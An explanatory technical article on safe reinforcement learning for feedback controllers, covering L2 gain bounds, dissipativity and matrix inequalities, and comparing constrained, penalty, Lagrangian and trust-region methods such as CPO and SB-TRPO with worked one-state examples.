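# Safe reinforcement learning for controllers: maximising reward under a hard performance requirement

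## What is a learned controller, and what can be required of it?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots are examples. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from equations, but they can also train them by reinforcement learning. A computer runs the controller, usually a neural network, in a simulator, scores the results, and adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score. Reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee how the controller will behave in situations the simulator never produced.

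Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to achieve the highest score possible while guaranteeing that it meets a requirement fixed by the designer. The requirement might, for example, limit how strongly the controlled system may amplify outside disturbances.

### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what the plant will do next. For a pendulum balancing upright, the state is the angle and the angular velocity. The controller acts on the plant through the control input u, here a motor torque, and receives the measurement y, which need not contain the whole state. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) simulate such a pendulum in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, with a controller that measures only the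 angle.

The disturbance d is any outside influence on the plant, such as wind or an unexpected load. The performance output e is the signal the designer wants to keep small, whether or not a sensor measures it.

The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the input changes the state, the state changes the measurement, and the controller uses the measurement to choose the next input. Open-loop control instead fixes the sequence of inputs in advance, so it cannot respond to an unexpected gust. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point out that control theory and reinforcement learning both study this loop but use different words for the same things. A controller in control theory is a policy in reinforcement learning, and a cost to minimise becomes a reward to maximise when its sign is flipped.

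The smallest useful example has one number for a state:

x' = x + u + d, with e = x and u = −kx.

Here x' is the rate of change of x. With no input and no disturbance, x' = x, so any deviation grows exponentially; a deviation of 1 reaches about 20 after three seconds. The controller measures x and pushes back in proportion to it, and the single parameter k sets how hard. Putting u = −kx into the first equation gives the closed loop:

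x' = −(k − 1)x + d.

### Controllers made of neural networks

The rule u = −kx is a straight line through the origin. A neural network replaces the line with a flexible curve. With one hidden layer, the network is u = W₁φ(W₀y + b₀) + b₁, where φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh, applied to each entry separately. Training adjusts the weights W₀ and W₁ and the offsets b₀ and b₁.

A network of this kind has no memory, so the same measurement always produces the same control input. This is a handicap for the pendulum, because a single angle reading doesn't show whether the pendulum is falling or on its way back up. A controller with memory has its own state, which it updates continuously from the measurements, so it can infer the velocity from how the angle has been changing. Junnarkar and colleagues build theirs from a linear differential equation for the memory and a set of activation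 functions (the φ above). Without the memory, it is an ordinary network. Their pendulum controller is small, with two memory states and 16 activation functions.

### How reinforcement learning tunes the parameters

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected total reward over a run of length T,

E[ ∫₀ᵀ r(x(t), u(t)) dt ],

where r is the reward earned at each moment, and the expectation E averages over the starting states and disturbances that the simulator draws at random. Training repeats a short cycle. The computer runs the current controller many times and records the states, inputs and rewards. It adds up the rewards, estimates from the records how a small change in each parameter would alter the expected total, and then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that promises more.

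The estimate is the hard part, because the parameters affect the total only by way of the plant, whose equations the learning program may not have. Policy gradient methods get round this with some deliberate randomness. During training the controller does not apply its preferred input exactly; it draws u from a probability distribution π centred on it. The policy gradient theorem, as Vernade and colleagues explain, then expresses the gradient of the expected reward without any derivative of the plant's dynamics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the estimator in its usual form: the average, over all recorded moments, of

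∇ log π(u | x) · Â.

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the recorded input more likely. The second factor, the advantage Â, estimates how much better that input turned out than the controller's usual behaviour from the same state.

In the one-state example, let the controller apply u = −kx plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The derivative of log π with respect to k is then −(u + kx)x/σ². Suppose x was positive and the noise made the push back stronger than −kx. Then u + kx is negative, so the derivative is positive. The update increases k if the stronger push worked better than expected, because  is then positive, and decreases k if it worked worse. The calculation does not use the equation x' = x + u + d.

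Such an estimate is only good near the controller that produced the records. Schulman and colleagues observe that taking many steps on the same batch of data often leads to destructively large changes, and their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a way of preventing them. Let ρ be the probability of a recorded input under the new controller divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

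min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Making a good input more than 1.2 times as likely as before then earns no further credit, and neither does making a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result found, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping −0.39. One task, a running robot called the half-cheetah, accounts for the negative figure.

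Junnarkar and colleagues train their controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The method is "proximal" in that its clipping discourages large changes in the controller from one update to the next, but clipping does not limit what the plant does.

### Stability and the L2 gain

The most basic requirement on a closed loop is stability. Suppose d = 0 and x = 0 is an equilibrium, a state the loop never leaves if it starts there. The equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as we like, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε at all later times. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, x(t) → 0 for all starting points near it. A linear closed loop x' = Ax is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix A has a negative real part. In the example, A is the single number −(k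 − 1), so the condition is k > 1.

Stability concerns what happens once the disturbance has gone. The L2 gain measures what the disturbance does while it acts and afterwards. Define the energy of a signal as the square root of its integrated square,

‖d‖ = ( ∫₀^∞ |d(t)|² dt )^½,

and let the loop start at rest. The L2 gain is then the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy,

sup ‖e‖ / ‖d‖,

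over every disturbance with finite, nonzero energy. For linear systems Caverly and Forbes (2019), in *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory*, list the same quantity under the name H-infinity norm. Stability and a bound on the L2 gain are both special cases of dissipativity, a limit on how fast a suitably defined stored energy can grow.

In the example the gain can be worked out by hand. Multiply the closed-loop equation by x and integrate from 0 to any time T. Since x(0) = 0,

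½x(T)² = −(k − 1)∫x² dt + ∫xd dt.

The left side cannot be negative, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the last integral by ‖x‖‖d‖. For k > 1 this gives (k − 1)‖x‖² ≤ ‖x‖‖d‖, so ‖x‖ ≤ ‖d‖/(k − 1) for every disturbance d.

Some come arbitrarily close to it. Let d be a pulse of constant height that lasts for a time T and then stops. Solving the equation gives the ratio

‖e‖/‖d‖ = (1/(k − 1)) · √( 1 − (1 − e^(−(k−1)T)) / ((k − 1)T) ),

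and the square root approaches 1 as the pulse gets longer. The gain is therefore exactly 1/(k − 1). Suppose now that the designer allows a gain of at most 0.5. That means 1/(k − 1) ≤ 0.5, or k ≥ 3. A controller with k = 2 is stable and still fails, because its gain is 1.

### Convex sets and matrix inequalities

With one parameter, the acceptable controllers form a half-line, which is easy to draw. A network has hundreds of parameters or more, so the set of acceptable controllers must be described in a form that a computer can search.

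Convexity makes searching easy. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The half-line k ≥ 3 is convex, since any number between two of its points is also at least 3, but the union of two separate intervals is not. If we minimise a linear function over a convex set, or look for the point of the set nearest to a given one, any point that no small step within the set can improve is optimal over the whole set.

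A linear matrix inequality (LMI) defines a convex set. Take symmetric matrices F₀, F₁, …, Fₘ and unknown numbers x₁, …, xₘ. The LMI is the condition

F₀ + x₁F₁ + … + xₘFₘ ≤ 0,

where "≤ 0" means that the matrix F on the left is negative semidefinite: zᵀFz ≤ 0 for every vector z, or equivalently F has no positive eigenvalue. Consider the matrix with rows (−p, q) and (q, −1), in which p and q are the unknowns. Completing the square gives

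zᵀFz = −(z₂ − qz₁)² − (p − q²)z₁²,

which is never positive exactly when p ≥ q². Every entry of the matrix is linear in p and q, yet the set that it describes has a curved edge, a parabola. The proof of convexity takes one line: the matrix at a blend of two solutions is the same blend of the two matrices, and a blend of negative semidefinite matrices is negative semidefinite.

A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. For example, the minimum of p − 2q over the set above is −1, at p = q = 1. Ready-made software can solve larger problems; Caverly and Forbes list more than a dozen solvers, some of them free.

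Many questions about closed loops, including stability, take this form. The linear system x' = Ax is asymptotically stable exactly when some positive definite matrix P (zᵀPz > 0 for every nonzero z) makes AᵀP + PA negative definite, and this condition is linear in the entries of P. For the A with rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3), the positive definite P with rows (5, 1) and (1, 1) works, since AᵀP + PA has −4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Finding a suitable P may take a solver, but checking it takes only a few multiplications and covers every starting state.

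### What a high average reward leaves open

A training run gives no comparable guarantee, because the reward is an average over the disturbances that the simulator happened to draw, while the L2 gain is a supremum over all disturbances of finite energy.

Suppose we test the one-state controller with k = 2 on pulses that last half a second. The formula above gives a ratio of 0.46 whatever the height of the pulse, which is under the limit of 0.5, and more runs with such pulses would give the same number. But a ten-second pulse gives 0.95, well over the limit. Simulation therefore cannot establish a bound, although a single bad disturbance can refute one. Testing a wider range of disturbances makes an unexpected violation less likely, but if the long pulse appears in only one run in a thousand, it barely changes the average reward.

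The reward may also leave out what the designer cares about. Junnarkar and colleagues gave their pendulum controllers a reward of −u²/200 per time step, which penalised only control effort. If the pendulum swung too far, the run stopped and each remaining step counted as 0, the highest possible reward. Networks trained without a requirement soon received almost perfect reward by applying no torque at all, and did not stabilise the pendulum. This was expected given the reward, and a designer who wanted an upright pendulum would normally penalise the angle as well. But a better reward would still be averaged over trials. As Vernade and colleagues put it, the control literature is full of controllers that are optimal for the nominal model and lack robust stability. Proving a bound that holds for every disturbance requires an argument that covers them all, like the few lines that gave 1/(k −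 1).

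## How are the reward and the requirement written as one constrained problem?

An average over simulated runs cannot prove a bound, and a bound alone gives no reason to prefer one acceptable controller to another. Junnarkar and colleagues combine the two in a single optimisation problem, in which the average is the quantity to maximise and the bound limits the choice of controller:

maximise over K: E[ ∫₀ᵀ r(x(t), u(t)) dt ]

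subject to: K makes the closed loop dissipative, and K has a given form.

K is the controller, and the objective is the same expected total reward as in ordinary training. The reward r can be almost any function of the state and the input. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that the training program can evaluate it. One of the paper's examples is a reward that drops to zero for the rest of a run once the plant violates a safety limit, which no quadratic function can express.

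The first constraint contains the requirement. A closed loop is dissipative if there is a storage function S, a nonnegative function of the loop's state, such that

S(x(τ)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀^τ s(d(t), e(t)) dt

for every disturbance and every time τ ≥ 0. The designer states the requirement by choosing the function s, called the supply rate. To limit the L2 gain to γ, the choice is s = γ²|d|² − |e|². If the loop starts at rest with S = 0, the left side cannot be negative, so ∫|e|² dt is at most γ² ∫|d|² dt. Taking square roots gives ‖e‖ ≤ γ‖d‖, which is the bound on the L2 gain. Choosing s = 0, with an S that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, gives stability.

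The second constraint fixes the controller's architecture, for instance a linear differential equation with 16 activation functions. The search is then over a finite number of parameters, but the best controller of that form may earn less reward than the best controller of any kind. In the one-state example, the controller has the form u = −kx, and k is the only parameter.

Junnarkar and colleagues call the requirement hard and the reward soft. A controller either meets a hard requirement or fails it, and no amount of reward makes up for failure. A higher reward is better, but no level of reward counts as failing.

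Aviation shows why a designer might want such a strict division. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) notes that US Federal Aviation Administration rules include stability margins, which measure how far the plant may depart from its model before the loop becomes unstable. Saving fuel doesn't make a controller acceptable if it misses its margin. The paper's optimisation problem has the same objective as the one above, but the constraint is that K must stabilise every plant in a family around the nominal one. Suppose, for example, that the actuator in the one-state example delivers only a fraction c of the commanded input. Without disturbances the loop is x' = (1 − ck)x, which is stable only if c > 1/k. The loop therefore stays stable if the actuator loses less than half the input when k = 2, or less than two thirds when k = 3.

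### The one-state example

Let the reward be −u², so that only control effort counts, and let each run start from x(0) = 1 with no disturbance. For k > 1 the state decays as e^(−(k−1)t). Over a long run the total cost, which is the reward with its sign flipped, is

∫u² dt = k² ∫ e^(−2(k−1)t) dt = k²/(2(k − 1)).

As k increases, the controller pushes harder but for a shorter time. The cost falls as k rises from 1 to 2, then increases. Among stabilising controllers, k = 2 has the lowest cost, 2, but its L2 gain is 1, above the limit of 0.5. Only k ≥ 3 meets the requirement, and the cost rises with k in that range, so the solution of the constrained problem is k = 3, with a cost of 2.25, an eighth more than at k = 2.

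Strictly speaking, k = 2 is the best choice only if stability is already a condition. With no condition at all the best choice is k = 0, which never pushes and costs nothing, while x grows like e^t. The reward does not contain x, so the divergence has no effect on the score. (The unconstrained pendulum networks ended up with the same solution.)

### What the average covers and what the proof covers

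The reward comes from runs of finite length, about two seconds in the pendulum experiments, while the requirement applies for all time. Run length can completely change the result of unconstrained training. If runs in the one-state example last only one second, the cost is 0.43 at k = 0.5, 1.00 at k = 1, 1.73 at k = 2 and 2.21 at k = 3. Training would therefore lower k towards 0, even from a stabilising value, because the runs end before the growth of x under a weak push adds much to the cost. With the requirement, the answer is k = 3 for every run length, because above 3 the cost always increases with k.

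The training runs in this example contain no disturbances, yet the controller that solves the constrained problem has a gain of 0.5 over all disturbances of finite energy. A poor choice of training disturbances can reduce the reward, but it cannot make the controller violate the bound on the gain.

The formulation also separates the design model of the plant from the training environment. The design model is the set of equations for which the designer proves the requirement. The training environment produces the rewards, and Junnarkar and colleagues allow it to be a more detailed simulator or even the real system. Proofs based on linear matrix inequalities need equations of a particular kind, whereas a policy gradient method only needs records of runs.

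Their second experiment, a flexible metal rod on a cart, uses this freedom. The training simulator includes the rod's bending and has four states. The design model treats the rod as rigid and has two states, plus an unknown block with a gain of at most 0.1 that represents the modelling error. Junnarkar and colleagues chose 0.1 so that the family of plants described by the design model includes the flexible one, which a proof for the rigid model alone would not have covered.

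The one-state example shows what can go wrong without such an allowance. Suppose the true plant is x' = 1.5x + u + d, while the design model still has the coefficient 1. Training on the true plant measures the true cost of each controller, but the condition k ≥ 3 comes from the design model. With k = 3 the true gain is 1/(3 − 1.5), or about 0.67, which violates the requirement. A design model that allowed any coefficient up to 1.5 would have required k ≥ 3.5. A more accurate training environment does not help here, because it affects only the ranking of the controllers that satisfy the design model's condition.

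### Subtracting the violation from the reward

A simpler approach would be to fold the requirement into the reward as a penalty and train as usual. For the example, this means minimising

∫u² dt + λ · max(0, gain − 0.5),

with a weight λ that the designer picks. Whether it works depends on the weight. Write g for the gain, so that k = 1 + 1/g. The control cost then becomes

k²/(2(k − 1)) = 1 + ½(g + 1/g).

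When λ is below 1.5, the sum of cost and penalty is smallest at g = 1/√(1 + 2λ), which is over the limit.

| Weight λ | Best k | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 2.73 | 0.58 |
| 1.4 | 2.95 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 or more | 3.00 | 0.50 |

(Stability is again assumed in the first row.) The threshold of 1.5 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which the minimum control cost falls as the limit loosens. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.51 reduces that minimum by about 0.015. If the penalty for the extra 0.01 of gain is less than this reduction, violating the limit lowers the sum of control cost and penalty.

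The multiplier is a slope at the solution of the constrained problem, so a designer has to solve that problem before knowing the multiplier. It also depends on the limit and the starting state. A limit of 0.25 requires a weight of 7.5. Starting the runs from x(0) = 2 quadruples the control cost and raises the required weight from 1.5 to 6.

A very large weight would work in this example, because there is a single parameter and a formula for the gain. It would not work with the smoother penalty λ(gain − 0.5)², whose slope is zero at the limit, so a small enough violation adds more reward than the penalty removes, whatever the weight. In a network with many parameters, a large penalty can also dominate the reward. Junnarkar and colleagues tried a penalty version of their method, which adds a weighted term to the training loss whenever the matrix in the dissipativity condition has a positive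 eigenvalue. It worked well on the pendulum. Of the weights they tested (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), 0.1 was the smallest whose final controller passed the dissipativity check. With that weight, the cost early in training was comparable to that of the constrained method, and training was steadier later on.

The penalty version failed on the flexible rod. All three training runs passed the check only when the weight reached 1, but at that weight training barely changed the parameters, and the reward was about a quarter of that with the constrained method. Smaller weights gave more reward, but the controllers failed the check. Two tasks with three training runs each are limited evidence, but the results match the pattern in the table and show a further problem, which is that a weight large enough to pass the check may stop the learning. In both tasks the guarantee came from the check after training,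 which would be just as valid for a controller trained in any other way.

Constrained Markov decision processes, a standard formulation in reinforcement learning, cap the average of a second cost instead of using a fixed penalty weight, but this does not bound that cost for every disturbance.

### Safety during training

The constrained problem applies the requirement only to the final controller, not to those tried during training. Trying controllers that violate the requirement is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real machine. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, gives the example of a helicopter rotor, where a trial-and-error learner might crash tens of thousands of helicopters before finding a stable controller.

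The least demanding guarantee covers only the final controller. For this case, Junnarkar and colleagues let the training program skip enforcing dissipativity on some updates, provided that it enforces it before anyone uses the controller.

A stronger guarantee covers every controller tried in training. In their main experiments, Junnarkar and colleagues enforce the requirement after each update, so every controller that starts a run meets it. This guarantee does not cover parameters that change while the plant is running. Kretchmar distinguishes static stability, where the network's weights are fixed, from dynamic stability, where they change as the network learns, and points out that testing each set of weights separately does not establish dynamic stability.

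Switching between two stable controller settings can make a system unstable. For example, a controller can make a spring either stiff or soft, and a little friction brings the attached mass to rest if either setting is kept. The mass is released at a distance of 1 from the centre with the stiff setting, for which x'' = −4x if we ignore the friction, and it passes the centre at a speed of 2. If the controller switches to the soft setting there, x'' = −x, the mass travels out to a distance of 2. If the controller switches back to stiff at the turning point and repeats the cycle, the swing nearly doubles each time the mass passes the centre.

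The one-state example does not have this problem, because the calculation that bounded its gain still works when k varies with time, as long as k never drops below 3. A simulator can avoid the problem by resetting the plant whenever the controller changes, but a machine that learns while it operates needs a proof that covers those changes.

Neither guarantee covers every action. In the example, the random noise that a policy gradient method adds to the input enters the equation where d does, so the gain bound limits its effect on x in proportion to its energy. But the bound sets no fixed limit on x, and a large enough gust will push the state past any limit the designer sets. If the plant must never exceed that limit, something has to check each action against the current state before the plant receives it, and the designer has to assume a limit on the disturbance. Such checks can keep a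 plant within bounds even when the learned controller would be unstable without them, so a guarantee for every action does not imply a guarantee for the controller itself.

### From safe regions of weights to the present problem

This order of priorities predates the formula. In 2000, Kretchmar wrote that stability is the primary goal of controller design, and that performance comes second, once stability is assured. His scheme keeps an ordinary linear controller in the loop and adds a neural network that corrects its command. Performance is already reasonable when learning starts, and the operator can switch the network off if it fails. The network learns to reduce the squared tracking error, where the tracking error is the gap between the plant's output and a reference signal.

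To keep the loop stable while the network learns, Kretchmar treats the network's nonlinearity and future weight changes as uncertainty. The ratio of a tanh unit's output to its input always lies between 0 and 1, so he replaces the unit with an unknown gain in that range. To cover future weight changes, he lets each weight W lie anywhere between W(1 − b) and W(1 + b). A stability test then finds how large the margins b can be. These margins define a safety region around the current weights, and reinforcement learning can change the weights freely inside it. Once the weights reach the edge, learning pauses until a new stability calculation is done. Young, Anderson and colleagues patented the arrangement under the title *Control system and technique employing reinforcement learning having stability and learning phases*.

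Kretchmar used two tests, which gave guarantees of different strength. The first was µ-analysis, a standard tool of robust control, but the commercial software for it assumed uncertainty that is linear and does not change with time. A learning network violates both assumptions, so Kretchmar accepted the results only as a good approximation. The second test used integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), inequalities that the inputs and outputs of a nonlinear or changing component always satisfy. It took longer to compute but gave a proof, provided that the network's weights changed slowly enough.

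In *Robust reinforcement learning control*, Kretchmar, Young and colleagues (2001) demonstrated the procedure on a simple control task. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007) applied the IQC version to networks with memory. They computed a range of weights within which the loop is stable and trained the network while guaranteeing stability throughout.

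In these methods the constraint is a region around the current weights, and its boundary may depend more on the region's shape than on where instability begins. Later work looked for convex descriptions of the stabilising controllers, so that a program could return a controller to the set after an update took it outside. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) alternates policy gradient updates with a step that enforces stability, using convex sets that approximate the stabilising controllers from inside. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) state the task as stabilising the plant and maximising a reward of arbitrary form. For linear plants, their convex condition is no more restrictive than the non-convex stability condition they derive it from. Both methods guarantee only stability, while the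 dissipativity constraint of 2024 also limits the effect of disturbances.

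## Why not put a budget on an average cost instead?

In most work on safe reinforcement learning, the designer instead defines a cost for each moment of a run, alongside the reward, and sets a budget for the expected total cost. This constraint needs no equations for the plant, because a simulator can record costs just as it records rewards.

The standard form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, for which papers in the field usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. Time advances in steps, and the next state depends, possibly at random, only on the current state and input. The problem is

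maximise over K: E[ Σ βᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σ βᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ B,

where c is the cost, B is the budget, and β is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

### An average and a worst case

The objective is the same as before except for the discount, but the constraint is now also an average, so rare disturbances have little effect on it. Suppose the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy is 0.1 in 99% of runs and 10 in the remaining 1%. The average is 0.199, well below a limit of 0.5, although the worst case is 20 times the limit.

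The total cost is also a sum of costs at separate moments, whereas the gain is a ratio of two energies, each of which depends on the whole signal. We can avoid this mismatch by using the negative of the supply rate as the cost, which is |e|² − 0.25|d|² for a gain limit of 0.5. With B = 0 and no discount, the budget then closely resembles the gain requirement. But it limits the total only on average, so a surplus under one disturbance can offset a violation under another.

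The one-state controller with k = 2, whose gain is 1, shows how easy that is. A half-second pulse of height 1 gives a total of −0.018 and a ten-second pulse gives +6.5, so the controller stays within the budget as long as fewer than about one run in 350 contains the long pulse.

Discounting weakens the constraint further. With β = 0.99, a common choice, a cost at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same cost at the start.

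A budget of zero is a special case because a cost that can never be negative has an expected total of zero only if each run has zero cost with probability 1. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) recommend a zero budget wherever a violation would be catastrophic. They argue that a positive budget turns part of the specification into a tuning parameter. However, simulated runs cannot establish that a controller meets a zero budget. If the true violation rate were 3 in 1,000 runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 runs.

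### Adjusting the penalty weight during training

The Lagrangian method searches for a suitable penalty weight during training, by alternating two steps.

1. In the policy step, the weight λ stays fixed and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO trains the controller on the reward r − λc.
2. In the multiplier step, the program measures the expected total cost, subtracts the budget, multiplies the difference by a step size and adds the result to λ. If λ would become negative, the program sets it to zero.

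The weight therefore rises while the controller is over budget and falls while it is under.

In the one-state example, let the reward be −u² and the cost x². Each run is long, starts from x(0) = 1, and has no disturbance or discount. The total cost is then 1/(2(k − 1)), so a budget of 0.25 requires k ≥ 3. For a given λ, the policy step minimises (k² + λ)/(2(k − 1)), which gives k = 1 + √(1 + λ). With a step size of 8, the method proceeds as follows.

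| Round | λ | k | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.82 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 2.87 | 0.267 |
| Limit | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.250 |

Every controller before the limit is over budget. A step size of 32 would instead overshoot in the second round, to λ = 8 and k = 4.

The limit is the same controller that the gain requirement selects, but only because of the starting state. If the runs start from x(0) = 0.5, the cost is a quarter as large and the budget requires only k ≥ 1.5. The method then settles on k = 2, which needs the least control effort and has twice the permitted gain.

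### When does the right weight exist?

Searching for λ only helps if some weight leads to the solution of the constrained problem. Non-convex problems may have no such weight, and the expected totals are not convex in the controller. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, under certain assumptions, this non-convexity does not rule out such a weight.

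For each λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the largest value, over all controllers, of

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − B).

D(λ) is never below P*, the best reward that a controller can earn within the budget, because the second term is never negative for such a controller. The duality gap is the smallest D(λ) minus P*. Under the theorem, this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, some controller stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition), and the search covers all controllers, including those that choose inputs at random.

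The proof uses the share of discounted time that a controller spends at each pair of state and input. Expected total reward and expected total cost are both linear in these shares. For any weighted average of two controllers' shares, there is a third controller with exactly those shares, so its reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero.

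Slater's condition fails when the budget is zero, because it requires a controller whose cost is strictly below the budget and no cost can be negative. Wagner and colleagues note that, in practice, a zero budget also means the multiplier can only rise, so the outcome depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value.

A zero gap guarantees only that the optimal value is right, and the policy step may still return the wrong controller. Suppose a run is a single choice between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and that the budget is 0.5. The best controller takes the risky action half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. But the policy step always picks the risky action when λ is below 1 and the safe one when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, all controllers tie. The gap is zero because D(1) = 0.5, but the method can switch between a controller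 that exceeds the budget and one that earns no reward. If the controller may not randomise, it must take the safe action, so P* = 0 and the gap is 0.5.

For a finite network Paternain and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the network can match the input probabilities of any controller to within ε in every state, the loss is at most

(largest reward + λ · largest cost) · ε/(1 − β),

where λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. They concede that the networks in common use mostly fall outside this result, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A controller such as u = −kx plus noise is more restricted still.

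Their convergence theorem also assumes that the policy step finds a near-optimal controller for every λ, which a policy gradient method cannot guarantee. The theorem bounds the value that D(λ) reaches, but not the cost of the controllers tried during training.

They illustrate both points with a small grid world in which the agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and may use the unsafe one at most 1% of the time. The gap vanished when they used an exact policy step. It shrank more slowly when they used a single policy gradient step instead, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. The gap grew when they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, and with the coarsest grouping the agent did not learn the task.

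*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the relatively simple search for the multiplier. That is fair for averages, but *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for worst cases. In it, a transition probability lies somewhere in a known interval, and the duality gap is positive. The gap disappears when the interval shrinks to a point. An L2 gain bound is also a worst case, so the theorem for averages does not guarantee that a multiplier would find the best controller under it.

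### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to keep every controller within the budget during training. Each update considers only a trust region, the set of controllers whose input probabilities are close to the current ones. CPO uses a local approximation to estimate which of these controllers meet the budget, then picks the one with the highest reward. If it finds none, it takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.

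Wagner and colleagues give a two-state example in which recovery steps get stuck under a zero budget. The controller can reach the reward only through the second state, where one of the two actions is unsafe. The best controller always enters that state and always takes the safe action there. But as long as the current controller has some chance of taking the unsafe action, entering more often raises the expected cost, so no CPO update makes entry more likely. If the initial controller enters 30% of the time, the trained controller can get at most 30% of the available reward.

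Their own method, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), requires only a set fraction of the possible cost reduction at each update, 75% in the main experiments. It calculates the step that would reduce the cost most within the trust region and the step that would raise the reward most, then blends them, using just enough of the first to achieve that fraction. A fraction of 100% gives CPO. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and, for fractions below 100%, to the highest reward at that cost. The proof does not cover the practical version, which relies on estimated gradients.

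They tested it on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2019 and other researchers have since extended. In the navigation tasks, a small robot, called Point or Car, must circle, push a box or reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the velocity tasks, a hopping or swimming robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All methods had a budget of zero and trained for 20 million steps, with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one violation near the end of training. The "safe reward" is the average reward, counting runs with a violation as 0.

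| Task | Violations, SB-TRPO | Violations, CPO | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian | Safe reward, SB-TRPO | Safe reward, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1% | 1% | 14% | 7.5 | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 21% | 23% | 41% | 0.33 | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 29% | 7% | 35% | 0.38 | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 32% | 14% | 53% | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 34% | 18% | 55% | 1.4 | −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0% | 0% | 42% | 860 | 880 |
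| Swimmer Velocity | 2% | 1% | 43% | 48 | −3.8 |

SB-TRPO has the best balance of the three, but in about a third of runs on the two goal tasks, its robots still break a constraint that is meant to be absolute. CPO's robots break it less often on those tasks, largely because they stay away from the area with the hazards and so never reach the goal. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs, since a robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets no signal, and partly to noise in the gradient estimates. They recommend adding safeguards when the controller is in use.

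They also gave four of the older methods a budget of 15 to see whether a looser limit would help. On the swimming task, CPO went from violations in 1% of runs to almost all of them, with a safe reward near zero. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that a looser budget on the easier tasks sacrifices safety without much gain in reward. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while the share of runs with a violation rose from 1% to 46%.

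Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the more usual positive budget, 25 per run. In a navigation task where each step in contact with a hazard costs 1, that allows an average of 25 such steps in a run of 1,000. They argue that penalties which start only at the limit make training unstable near it. Their method, IP3O, adds to the PPO loss a weight η times a function of the excess z, the expected cost minus the budget:

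z if z ≥ 0, and α(e^(z/α) − 1) if z < 0.

Reducing the cost further still lowers the loss just inside the budget, but this incentive fades far inside it, where the function flattens out at −α.

Hazra and colleagues state that minimising this loss solves the original problem whenever η is at least as large as the multiplier. The one-state example contradicts this. With the budget of 0.25, the multiplier is 3, but for η = 20 (their setting) and α = 0.1 the minimum lies at k ≈ 4.1 instead of 3, which is safe because it keeps the cost below the budget. At the limit, a small reduction in cost adds three times that amount in control effort but 20 times that amount in incentive, so the loss keeps falling as k rises past 3.

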